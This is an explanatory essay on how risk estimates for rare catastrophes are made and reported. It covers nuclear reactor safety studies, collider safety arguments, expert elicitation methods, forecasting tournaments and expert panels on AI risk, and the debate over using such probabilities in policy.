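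These comparisons had two flaws. The figure for car accidents came from counting deaths and the one for reactors from a calculation about events that had not happened, yet both appeared in one table as if they were equally reliable. The comparisons also covered only deaths soon after an accident. Elsewhere in the summary, the team estimated that an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year could cause about 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades. The comparison with earthquakes and fires left out these cases, which add up to several thousand. The team explained in a footnote that similar data did not exist for the other hazards.

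Rasmussen's team wrote that "a broader segment of society" should judge whether nuclear power was acceptable. They conceded that nobody could prove they had included every possible accident, though they thought it unlikely that they had missed an important one. They put the uncertainty in their probabilities at a factor of five in either direction. The NRC was less careful in its press release, calling the risk "very low compared with other natural and man-made risks".

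### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

Congressman Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the NRC, wrote to the agency with misgivings about the study, especially its summary. In July 1977 the NRC set up a review group under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The seven members held a wide range of views on nuclear safety.

In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound and urged the NRC to use it more. They could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that the error bounds were "greatly understated". They blamed thin data, the study team's inability to quantify common-cause failures, and some incorrect statistical methods.

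The reviewers found that common-cause failures probably made the estimates too low, while cautious regulatory assumptions, and the lack of any credit for operators who improvise, made them too high. They doubted the study's conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. They also thought it impossible in principle to complete a fault tree, so an analyst can at best give reasonable assurance that the missing branches matter little. The study was so hard to follow that outside experts had struggled to check its calculations.

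The complaint about error bounds matters because an unbiased best estimate can still mislead. If the best estimate is one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years and the uncertainty is a factor of five, the pessimistic figure is one in 4,000, or one meltdown every 40 years among 100 reactors. If the true uncertainty is a factor of 30, the pessimistic figure is about one every seven years. A government could reasonably accept the first risk and reject the second. In *Nuclear Reactors*, an edition of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis answered "That's exactly right" when the presenter asked whether the findings might be right with no way of measuring whether they were.

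The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, disagreed. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* argues that the study's results were probably quite pessimistic, and that if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four. But Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist in Lewis's own group, doubted in a footnote that the method could ever give high confidence that the meltdown rate was well below the limit set by experience.

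The NRC accepted the review. On 18 January 1979 its chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a policy statement in which the commission withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable. It told staff they could still use the method to compare designs and rank possible accidents, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision. Anyone who compared reactors with other hazards had to state the wide uncertainty and the difficulty, which von Hippel had also pointed out, of trusting estimates far below the values set by experience.

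After the retraction, the NRC had less to correct in licensing than in its public statements. A staff survey, which the NRC lawyer Stephen Lewis (1979) sent to a licensing appeal board that March, found that the study had played a substantive role in only a few licensing cases. But most of the agency's letters on the subject had not properly described the uncertainties.

On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the policy statement, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The accident involved a small loss of coolant and operator error, both of which Rasmussen's team had identified as major contributors to the risk. Lewis's group had warned six months earlier that the NRC was still giving these causes too little attention in its research and regulation. *The Reactor Safety Study*, Wellock's short web history for the NRC, credits the accident with rescuing the method, because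 the commissions that investigated it called for more risk assessment. The study's ranking of causes would have helped the AEC and the NRC before the accident, but they made too little use of it and publicised the overall number, which nobody could check.

### Calculated rates and the world record

By 2011, reactors around the world had run for a total of 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core-damage accidents in that time: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986, and Fukushima in 2011, where the three damaged reactors can count as one accident or three. That is one accident every 2,000 to 5,000 reactor-years.

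Other authors get different rates by counting accidents differently. Siu and colleagues collected published estimates that use the same arithmetic but range from one in 10,000 to one in 500, a factor of 20. One author included 11 damaged reactors, some of them early or experimental, while another counted only three severe accidents.

Most of the rates analysts calculate are much lower. *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants “So Safe”?* (Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compiles recent figures for pressurised-water reactors, the most common type, and for newer designs. The figures cover accidents that begin inside the plant while it is running, and leave out earthquakes, tsunamis and, where possible, internal flooding.

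| Reactors | Core damage per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| World record to 2011 | 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 2,000 |
| Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Older American pressurised-water reactors, average | about 1 in 42,000 |
| Japanese reactors of the same generation, average | about 1 in 400,000 |
| AP1000, a newer American design | about 1 in 4 million |

The 1975 figure has held up better than its reputation suggests. At one accident per 20,000 reactor-years, about 0.75 accidents would be expected worldwide in 15,000 reactor-years, and the chance of three or more would be about 4 per cent. The true rate was therefore probably higher. A rate four or five times higher would fit the record well, and an error of that size is close to the margin Rasmussen's team gave for its probabilities and to the largest error EPRI thought possible. The test is rough, because the study covered American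 water-cooled reactors and Chernobyl was a very different Soviet design.

Siu and colleagues reject such comparisons as a basis for regulation. Averaging over the world's reactors treats them all as if they had the same design and were run the same way, but calculated rates for American plants alone differ by more than a factor of ten. The average also ignores decades of improvements, many prompted by accidents or risk assessments. These are good reasons not to apply the world average to a particular plant. Siu and colleagues concede, however, that a large gap between the calculations and the record should prompt analysts to re-examine their models.

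But if only a plant's own history counts, as this defence holds, no plant will ever run for long enough to test a rate of one in 42,000. Critics complain that no risk assessment predicted Fukushima. Siu and colleagues reply that the assessments do not make predictions, but describe what analysts currently know about what could happen and how likely it is. That is a fair account of a probability, but it means that almost no accident could prove the number wrong.

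Analysts can check the component failure rates used in the calculation. NRC studies of pumps, valves and other components found that their failure rates in service were generally consistent with the rates in the models. Such checks cannot show whether the tree is missing branches or whether the failures are as independent as the analyst assumed.

The Japanese figures show how much depends on such choices. Narukawa and colleagues found that calculated accident rates were about ten times lower for Japanese plants than for American plants of the same generation and broadly similar design. One major addition after Fukushima, a special facility for handling severe accidents, only about halves the calculated rate, so it cannot explain the gap by itself. The Japanese models also use lower failure rates for several important components and represent accidents differently. Narukawa and colleagues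 conclude that the low rates do not directly measure safety, and they warn that a plant's owner who underestimates the risk can use the result to justify making no changes.

The best argument for the method is that a plant's analysts can be wrong by a factor of ten about the chance of a meltdown and still be right that a cheap change would remove one of its main causes. Over the decades, risk assessments drew regulators' attention to the loss of all electrical power, to fires and floods inside plants, and to backup systems that rules had classed as unimportant to safety. They also let engineers from different fields compare the risks of a burst pipe and a hurricane on one scale. Many of the changes plant owners later made were specific to one plant, and nobody could have identified them from a world average.

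Ranking the causes of an accident is safer than relying on its total probability, because an error that affects every branch equally doesn't change the ranking. The ranking can still mislead if a branch is missing, since that branch gets no rank. A uniform error can also change which events fall below a cut-off. The NRC's draft one-in-a-million cut-off for "non-credible" events depends on absolute probabilities, which Lewis's group advised against estimating without adequate data.

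### When the argument itself is wrong

Even a careful analyst can make a mistake that no error bound covers. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) works out how this possibility affects very small probabilities. When a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. The reader wants a probability that also accounts for the possibility that the argument is wrong.

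Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. A catastrophe must happen either with a sound argument or with an unsound one, so its probability is the sum of those two cases:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability of two things both being true is the probability of the second multiplied by the probability of the first given the second. This gives the formula:

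P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The report gives only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose that this is one in a billion, that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being unsound, and that an unsound argument would leave a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The case where the argument is sound then adds just under one in a billion to the total chance of catastrophe. The case where it is unsound adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the chance that the argument had been unsound would be about 99.9 per cent.

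This correction matters only when the probability is very small and the stakes are high. If a sound argument puts the risk at 10 per cent, adding one in a million makes no noticeable difference. An extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire is also too minor to justify further analysis.

A one in a thousand chance of error is a realistic, if not optimistic, assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals. Many flawed papers do not warrant retraction, so the rate of serious errors is probably higher. In a sample of papers from Nature and the British Medical Journal, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get the dose wrong in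 about 1 to 2 per cent of cases.

Ord and colleagues divide the possible errors into three kinds, so that a reviewer can look for each:

- Calculation: NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.
- Model: On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that its designers expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15. They understood the physics, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew.
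- Theory: Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody then knew about radioactivity, which keeps the planet warm.

Castle Bravo is the most troubling of these for governments that rely on expert advice. Its designers were specialists in a mature science who knew that a mistake could kill people, and the yield was nearly twice their highest prediction.

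### The particle colliders

Ord and colleagues tested their idea on the safety reports for two machines that smash particles together at almost the speed of light, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva. Some people feared that a collision could destroy the Earth. It might tip empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at the speed of light, create a particle of "strange matter" that converts ordinary matter into more of itself, or create a black hole that swallows the planet.

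Physicists usually answer by pointing to cosmic rays, which are high-energy particles from space. Many have more energy than any collider can produce, and they have been striking the Moon and stars for billions of years without destroying them. For RHIC, one group of physicists refined this argument because debris from a cosmic ray usually flies off at high speed, whereas debris from a head-on collision in a machine may be slow enough to react with the matter around it. They put the risk from strange matter at less than 2 in a billion per year of operation.

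Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the risk they reported.

RHIC had been running for five years when the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety case. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because even if disasters that destroy planets were common, all observers would find that their own planet had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this using a model of when planets form, and concluded that the risk from accelerators was less than one in a trillion a year.

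The episode confirms that experts can miss a serious gap in an argument meant to show that the whole planet is safe. But the repaired argument still pointed to a tiny risk, so a flawed argument for safety does not mean that the machine is dangerous. One reassuring case provides little evidence about P(X|not A), which is how often a flaw does conceal a danger.

For the LHC, the main worry was black holes. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano (2008) gave three arguments in sequence, each meant to hold if the one before it failed:

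1. Several physical theories imply that any black hole the machine made would decay almost at once.
2. If black holes did not decay, they probably could not get rid of their electric charge either. Cosmic rays would then have made charged black holes too, and these would already have revealed any danger.
3. If black holes were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to consume the Earth within its natural lifetime, or grow so fast that they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

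Ord and colleagues praised this structure but did not think it settled the question. They asked what someone would have to believe to accept the risk. With about 6.5 billion people then alive, a society that would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths would need the chance of the Earth's destruction to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety case had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would still have to be below 0.15 per cent. They saw no argument for a figure that low and recommended that people from outside physics join the review.

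### Objections to the correction

Extra uncertainty could just as well lower a risk estimate near 50 per cent as raise it, but a probability of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. If the argument for that figure is unsound, almost any value for the chance of catastrophe will be higher than one in a billion and will raise the total.

A more serious complaint is that the reasoning seems to imply that we shouldn't even drop a pencil, since nobody can completely rule out that doing so will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of a way a falling pencil could do this, so holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to cause the disaster, and the two possibilities cancel out. This reply works for pencils, but it means the correction applies only where there is a plausible mechanism for harm. Only people who know the subject can say which mechanisms are plausible,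 so a non-physicist cannot tell from the formula whether strange matter is more like a pencil or Castle Bravo.

Critics can also apply the formula to Ord and colleagues' own argument, which may be flawed. Ord and colleagues accept this and calculate the effect. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and readers should take the original one in a billion at face value, the 10 per cent chance that they are right still gives a risk of about one in 10 million, a hundred times the original figure.

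The strongest objection is that the two new terms are guesses, and the one-in-a-million result in Ord and colleagues' example depends heavily on them. If the chance of catastrophe under an unsound argument is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total falls to about 2 in a billion, only twice the reported figure. Ord and colleagues answer that even crude estimates show when a reported probability is too small to take literally. They are right, but their method does not give the minister a reliable number to replace it.

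Guesses at the missing term are better for some technologies than for others. For a reactor, analysts can base the guess on the accident record. The AP1000, for example, has a calculated accident rate of one in 4 million. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the analysis is badly wrong, and that if it is, the reactor does no better than the world record of one in 5,000. The corrected rate is then about one in 450,000, roughly nine times higher. Engineers can use evidence to debate both assumptions. There is no comparable record for estimating the chance that a particle collider would destroy the planet if its safety analysis were wrong.

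Ord and colleagues think that independent arguments make an undetected flaw less dangerous. If each of two arguments has a one in 1,000 chance of being unsound, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both fail is one in a million. But arguments can fail for a shared reason, as the two pumps did. If 5 per cent of the flaws affect both arguments, the chance that both fail rises to about one in 20,000. The first two LHC arguments both rely on current theories of black holes, so a mistake in the physics could undermine both. The third relies more on observations of stars, so it is a better backup than another argument from theory would be.

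Ord and colleagues suggest other ways to catch errors. A second team can repeat the calculation without seeing the first team's work. One group can try to prove that the technology is dangerous while another tries to prove that it is safe, and the two can criticize each other's arguments over several rounds. Analysts can also use their model to predict smaller, more common accidents and compare the predictions with what happens. This last method suits reactors, where leaks and pump failures happen often enough to count. It helps little with a machine whose only feared accident is the end of the world. The case for that machine's safety depends on how independent the supporting arguments are, and experts have to judge their independence without any data.

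## Collecting expert judgements and reporting disagreement

A government that wants to estimate the chance that people lose control of an AI system, or that a published experiment helps someone start a pandemic, has to ask experts for their opinions. It cannot use a fault tree, because there are no records of component failures to count and specialists disagree about which steps would lead to disaster. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for collecting experts' probability judgements where data are lacking, and it is meant to let outsiders inspect the process. The result still depends on whom the organisers ask, how they define the event and how they combine the answers.

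### Delphi rounds and test questions

Organisers of a structured exercise usually begin by defining the event precisely enough that two people could later agree on whether it had happened. Each expert then gives an estimate in private, often as a range, with written reasons. Experts see each other's answers only after committing to their own, because people in open meetings tend to follow whoever speaks first or has the highest rank.

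The Delphi method collects expert judgements over several anonymous rounds, with feedback between them. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed it in the early 1950s at RAND, an American military think tank. In an early exercise they asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, a factor of 100. After several rounds of questionnaires and feedback, they ranged from 167 to 360, a factor of about two, but nobody could check whether they had moved closer to the truth. Experts may converge because they have learned something or because they have seen what the majority thinks.

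Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, wanted organisers to test experts before counting their opinions. The experts first answer questions from their own field whose answers only the organisers know. For each question, they give a best estimate and a range they are 90% sure contains the true value. This measures calibration, or how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Over 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain the true value about 18 times. An expert whose ranges contain it only 10 times is badly overconfident, because a well-calibrated expert would do that poorly by chance in fewer than one in 100,000 such tests.

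Cooke multiplies the calibration score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can be right by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The product is the expert's weight in the final average, and experts with very poor calibration get no weight.

In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies that used the method. In most cases nobody knew the answers to the questions that mattered, so Colson and Cooke set the weights using 80 per cent of each study's test questions and scored the combined forecasts on the rest. Weighting the experts beat a simple average in 26 of the 33 studies. The weighted forecasts did better because their ranges were narrower, although the simple averages were somewhat better calibrated.

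The method needs test questions that resemble the real question. Volcanologists advising on an evacuation can answer questions about past eruptions. An expert on AI takeover or engineered plagues can answer questions about software or laboratory accidents, but a good score on those may be weak evidence of skill at judging the chance of a catastrophe.

### Three averages of one panel

Suppose five equally weighted experts estimate the chance that a technology will cause a catastrophe within ten years. Their answers are 0.01, 0.1, 0.1, 10 and 40 per cent. The organisers could report any of three averages:

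- The mean, which is the sum divided by five, is about 10 per cent.
- The median, which is the middle answer, is 0.1 per cent.
- The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the five numbers multiplied together, is about 0.5 per cent.

A minister who heard "10 per cent" and one who heard "0.1 per cent" would have received advice from the same five people.

The mean makes sense if each expert is equally likely to be the one who understands the technology. Under that assumption, it follows from the same rule of probability that Ord and colleagues used to combine sound and unsound safety arguments. But the highest answers dominate the mean, and in this panel one person's answer accounts for 8 of its 10 percentage points.

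The geometric mean treats the step from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent as being as large as the step from 1 to 10 per cent, so a very low answer counts as much as a very high one. This suits a panel whose members are all making rough guesses at the same quantity. But a single answer of zero reduces the whole panel's estimate to zero. Bates's essay contest entry, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argued that means mislead when estimates span several orders of magnitude, and put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 per cent.

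Extreme answers have little effect on the median, but it can change abruptly when a panel has two camps. If the organisers replaced one of the experts who said 0.1 per cent with another who said 10 per cent, the median would rise from 0.1 to 10 per cent, while the mean would rise only from 10 to 12 per cent. Whoever selects the members of an evenly divided panel may therefore determine its median.

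The right average depends on why the experts disagree, so no formula can determine it. The organisers can publish all five experts' answers. A minister would then see that three experts consider the risk tiny, two consider it large, and none gave an answer close to half a per cent.

### How well experts forecast

The American psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of expert forecasts. From the mid-1980s to 2003 he collected 82,361 forecasts from 284 people who earned their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. A typical question had three possible answers, such as increase, decrease or stay about the same. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the experts were on average about as accurate as someone who gave every outcome the same chance, and less accurate than simple rules that extrapolated recent trends. About 15 per cent of the events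 they had called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of the events they had called certain did not happen.

Tetlock's experts were forecasting politics, where many people's choices interact and commentators rarely have to record whether they were right. His results suggest that a panel's confidence is weak evidence when its members have never had to compare their forecasts with what happened. They do not show that engineers are equally bad at estimating how often a valve sticks.

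In forecasting tournaments for the American intelligence agencies between 2011 and 2015, Tetlock and his colleagues identified a small group of volunteers who stayed unusually accurate from year to year, and called them superforecasters. Most of the questions concerned events within about a year.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts estimated much larger and more distant risks. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. From June to October they made forecasts, argued in teams and revised their answers. The organisers offered money for accuracy and for persuasive written arguments. They could not wait until 2100 to score the long-range forecasts, so they rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers.

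The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in population below 5,000. These were the median forecasts for AI:

| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

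Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views. They suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their beliefs, and did so more freely when events were too distant for a wrong forecast to embarrass them. As evidence, they cite their finding that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run.

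The gap may also reflect who took part. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, readers noted that about 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Another reader cited a survey of the general public that the institute ran alongside the tournament. When the question about extinction used odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages, the answers were lower by a factor of about a million. An institute employee replied that the wording probably affected the tournament's participants less, but the institute had not tested this.

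By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that level in July 2025. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

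Individual participants did no better than an algorithm that assumed nothing would change. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than the typical participant, but it did not beat a simple extrapolation of current trends. The institute also compared each person's short-run accuracy with their long-run estimates, to learn whose fears deserved more weight, and found no relationship. The participants' records so far are therefore almost no help to a minister deciding whether to believe the 3 per cent or the 0.38 per cent estimate.

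Software can now do much of this forecasting. The website Metaculus regularly sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI bots, using questions that resolve within months, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. The bots lost by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 points over 99 questions in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the professionals' latest lead at 0.26 points, which is far too small to distinguish from luck. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points, so adding weaker forecasters to a panel can make it worse, as Cooke's method of weighting assumes.

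The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, though the human forecasts dated from 2024. The forecasters could see a prediction market's current price on some questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested, human or machine, had reliably beaten that price.

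Governments can therefore get good short-range forecasts cheaply, but neither comparison shows whether people or machines can distinguish a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe from a one-in-a-million risk. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to such risks because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly.

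### A panel of 272 experts on AI

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues from the University of Queensland and other institutions ran a Delphi exercise on AI, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to weapons. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030. The experts answered in September, then saw the other experts' answers and comments and could revise their own in October and November.

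The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if organisations and governments added no new safeguards. The highest estimates were 21.5 per cent for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21 per cent for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. With "pragmatic" safeguards, both fell to 12 per cent. Five risks stayed above 10 per cent, and all 24 stayed above 5 per cent.

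These figures sound much more alarming than the tournament's, mainly because Saeri and colleagues define catastrophe much more broadly. They divide harm into ten areas, including deaths, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms, and count a risk as catastrophic if it reaches the top level in any one of them. The top level starts at 1 million for deaths and $100 billion for financial loss.

Those two thresholds differ greatly in severity. Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage in 2005 and killed fewer than 2,000 people. American regulators typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so by that measure a million deaths would be at least 100 times worse than a $100 billion loss, yet the scale gives both the same score. Ordinary losses also seem to count as a catastrophe if they add up to enough over the five years. One participant, writing about discrimination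 by AI in hiring, insurance and lending, considered losses of $20 billion a year, which would total $100 billion over that period. If other participants reasoned the same way, part of the 10 per cent reflects steady economic damage rather than a disaster.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that some experts may have focused on money because it is easy to count. They raised the financial threshold from $10 billion during pilot tests, after finding that some AI risks already cost more than that each year. They point out that the persuasion tournament's forecasts for 2030 were much lower, between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent, partly because the tournament set the threshold for a catastrophe at about 800 million deaths.

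The published probabilities are means, so a few very high answers can lift them above 10 per cent even if most of the panel answered lower. This may have happened here, because the experts differed most over the probability of catastrophe. The headline finding that "experts judged" 18 risks to be above 10 per cent describes an average and does not show that most of the experts held that view. The team published its data, so others can calculate the medians.

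The team recruited experts through invitations, referrals and a public self-nomination form. Of the 826 people whose invitations it could track, 20 per cent took part. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. People who choose that career and agree to answer a long survey about it are probably more worried than other experts on AI. Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems' lack of transparency.

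Combining the 18 risks into one probability would be a mistake because the categories overlap. One event, such as an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, could count under several. If the risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance, at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent likely, but Saeri and colleagues warn against this inference. They are less careful about the 10 per cent threshold. In a footnote they call it a descriptive reference level, sensitive to small changes in the scale, but in their conclusion they call a risk of that size unacceptable under most frameworks for managing risk.

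The panel agreed more about who should act. For most risks, it judged governments and the developers of general-purpose AI most responsible, and users and the public most exposed. Its ranking of the risks is less informative than it looks, because the five most severe have average scores between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, no more than 27 per cent chose the same risk.

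### Whether governments should use such numbers

Two computer scientists at Princeton University, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, think governments should ignore estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they describe three ways to justify a probability and argue that all of them fail for extinction from AI.

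A forecaster can base an estimate on similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI. A forecaster can also calculate from a trusted theory. Astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids because they know how the frequency of impacts falls with size, but nobody has an equivalent theory of technological progress and politics. Without either, a forecaster can appeal to a good track record, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to an unprecedented event, and that track records are almost useless for identifying people who exaggerate rare risks.

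They support this last claim with a thought experiment. Two forecasters know the true probability of everything they forecast, but one of them never gives a probability below 1 per cent. Their forecasts differ only on the rarest events, and then only slightly, so their scores on ordinary questions look almost the same. With one common scoring rule, evaluators would need about 100 million forecasts to be confident which forecaster was better, and with another they would need about a trillion.

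Those totals assume that the forecasters answer separate sets of questions covering every level of probability. Evaluators who asked only about rare events would need far fewer questions. Suppose a forecaster gives 1 per cent to each of 300 unrelated events. If that figure is right, there is about a 95 per cent chance that at least one will happen. If the true chance of each is one in a million, almost certainly none will. A few hundred questions could therefore expose an exaggeration that large, but they would have to concern events such as dam failures or rare diseases, and skill at forecasting those might not carry over to AI either.

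Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they could accept, and that putting a percentage on a guess does not make it such a reason. They add that people who study AI risk tend to be people who already fear it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a follow-up to the persuasion tournament in which 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants tried to find the source of their disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor read the results as showing that much of the disagreement came from differences in worldview that went well beyond AI.

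In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Molly Hickman (2024) replied that probabilities can be useful to policymakers even for rare or unique events. Hickman worked for Metaculus, a forecasting platform with an interest in the answer. According to a summary of the paper, stated probabilities let others see who has been right about AI progress, and they can supplement methods such as scenario planning.

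A government cannot avoid guessing by refusing to write down a number, which is a more basic difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion a year and would halve the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The measure is worth its cost if that chance is above 0.2 per cent, because half of 0.2 per cent of $1 trillion is $1 billion. A minister who rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower. Stating the guess at least lets other people challenge it.

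Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom, and that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. This works well for cheap measures such as better cybersecurity. It doesn't settle expensive choices, such as whether to halt the training of larger models, because the right answer depends on how large the risk is. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader commented under the essay that nobody can be confident about that either if the risk can't be estimated.

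They have good reason to object to single numbers without explanations. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, put the chance of disaster from AI at 15 per cent and considered herself an optimist. When officials interpret the same number so differently, an adviser does better to give them a range, the reasons behind it, and the level of risk at which the decision would change. For the $1 billion measure, the experts would only have to judge whether the yearly chance is above or below 0.2 per cent. They may still disagree, but the minister will know what they disagree about.

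### When a consensus hides a disagreement

Committees often prefer to agree on a text. In *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006), the philosopher of science John Beatty studied one such case, a panel of geneticists that the US National Academy of Sciences assembled in 1955 to recommend a limit on public exposure to radiation. The members disagreed about how to estimate the genetic harm, and some doubted that anyone could. They still recommended a single limit, an average of 10 roentgens to the reproductive organs by the age of 30.

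Beatty calls such a result joint acceptance, meaning that each member agrees to let a statement stand as the group's position without necessarily believing it. The geneticists feared that if they argued in public, nobody would listen to them and officials less concerned about heredity would set the limit instead. Their fear was reasonable, but readers of a jointly accepted text cannot tell whether the members all believe it or have merely stopped objecting. The UN's AI panel at least presented its first report as only a "broad consensus", but readers still could not see who disagreed with what. Line-by-line approval of IPCC summaries can similarly hide disputes among governments.

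Advisory bodies can show their disagreements in several ways. They can publish every member's estimate, as the Delphi team did anonymously. They can print minority reports, or at least dissenting footnotes like the one Frank von Hippel added to the Lewis review of reactor safety. They can also record votes. Members of the US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees vote simultaneously so that nobody can wait to see how colleagues vote. They then explain their votes for the record.

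Named votes expose panel members to pressure from employers, companies and governments. Lobbyists can also use one dissenter to suggest that a field is evenly split. Publishing the vote count makes this harder, because readers can see whether one member in 20 dissented or nearly half did.

A dispute over bird flu research shows how much vote counts can add to a report of expert advice. In 2011 two research groups, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, wanted to publish experiments on how the H5N1 virus might spread between mammals. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a group of outside experts, whether the papers could help someone cause a pandemic. In December the board unanimously advised the researchers and journals to publish the main conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the work.

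The board met again at the end of March 2012. By then the researchers had revised their papers, the government had adopted a new policy on overseeing such research, and participants at a World Health Organization meeting had favoured full publication. Board members also received a classified briefing. They voted 18 to 0 for full publication of the American group's revised paper, and 12 to 6 for publishing the Dutch group's paper after further changes. The government accepted the advice, and both papers appeared within three months.

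Without the counts, officials would have received two similar recommendations in favour of publication. The counts showed that a third of the voting members still opposed publishing one of the papers. The unanimous vote in December had been less informative because it did not show how firmly the members held their view, which most of them reversed within four months. They had new evidence, so changing their minds was not in itself a failure. Private estimates from each member in December and March would have shown how much the evidence had changed their views.

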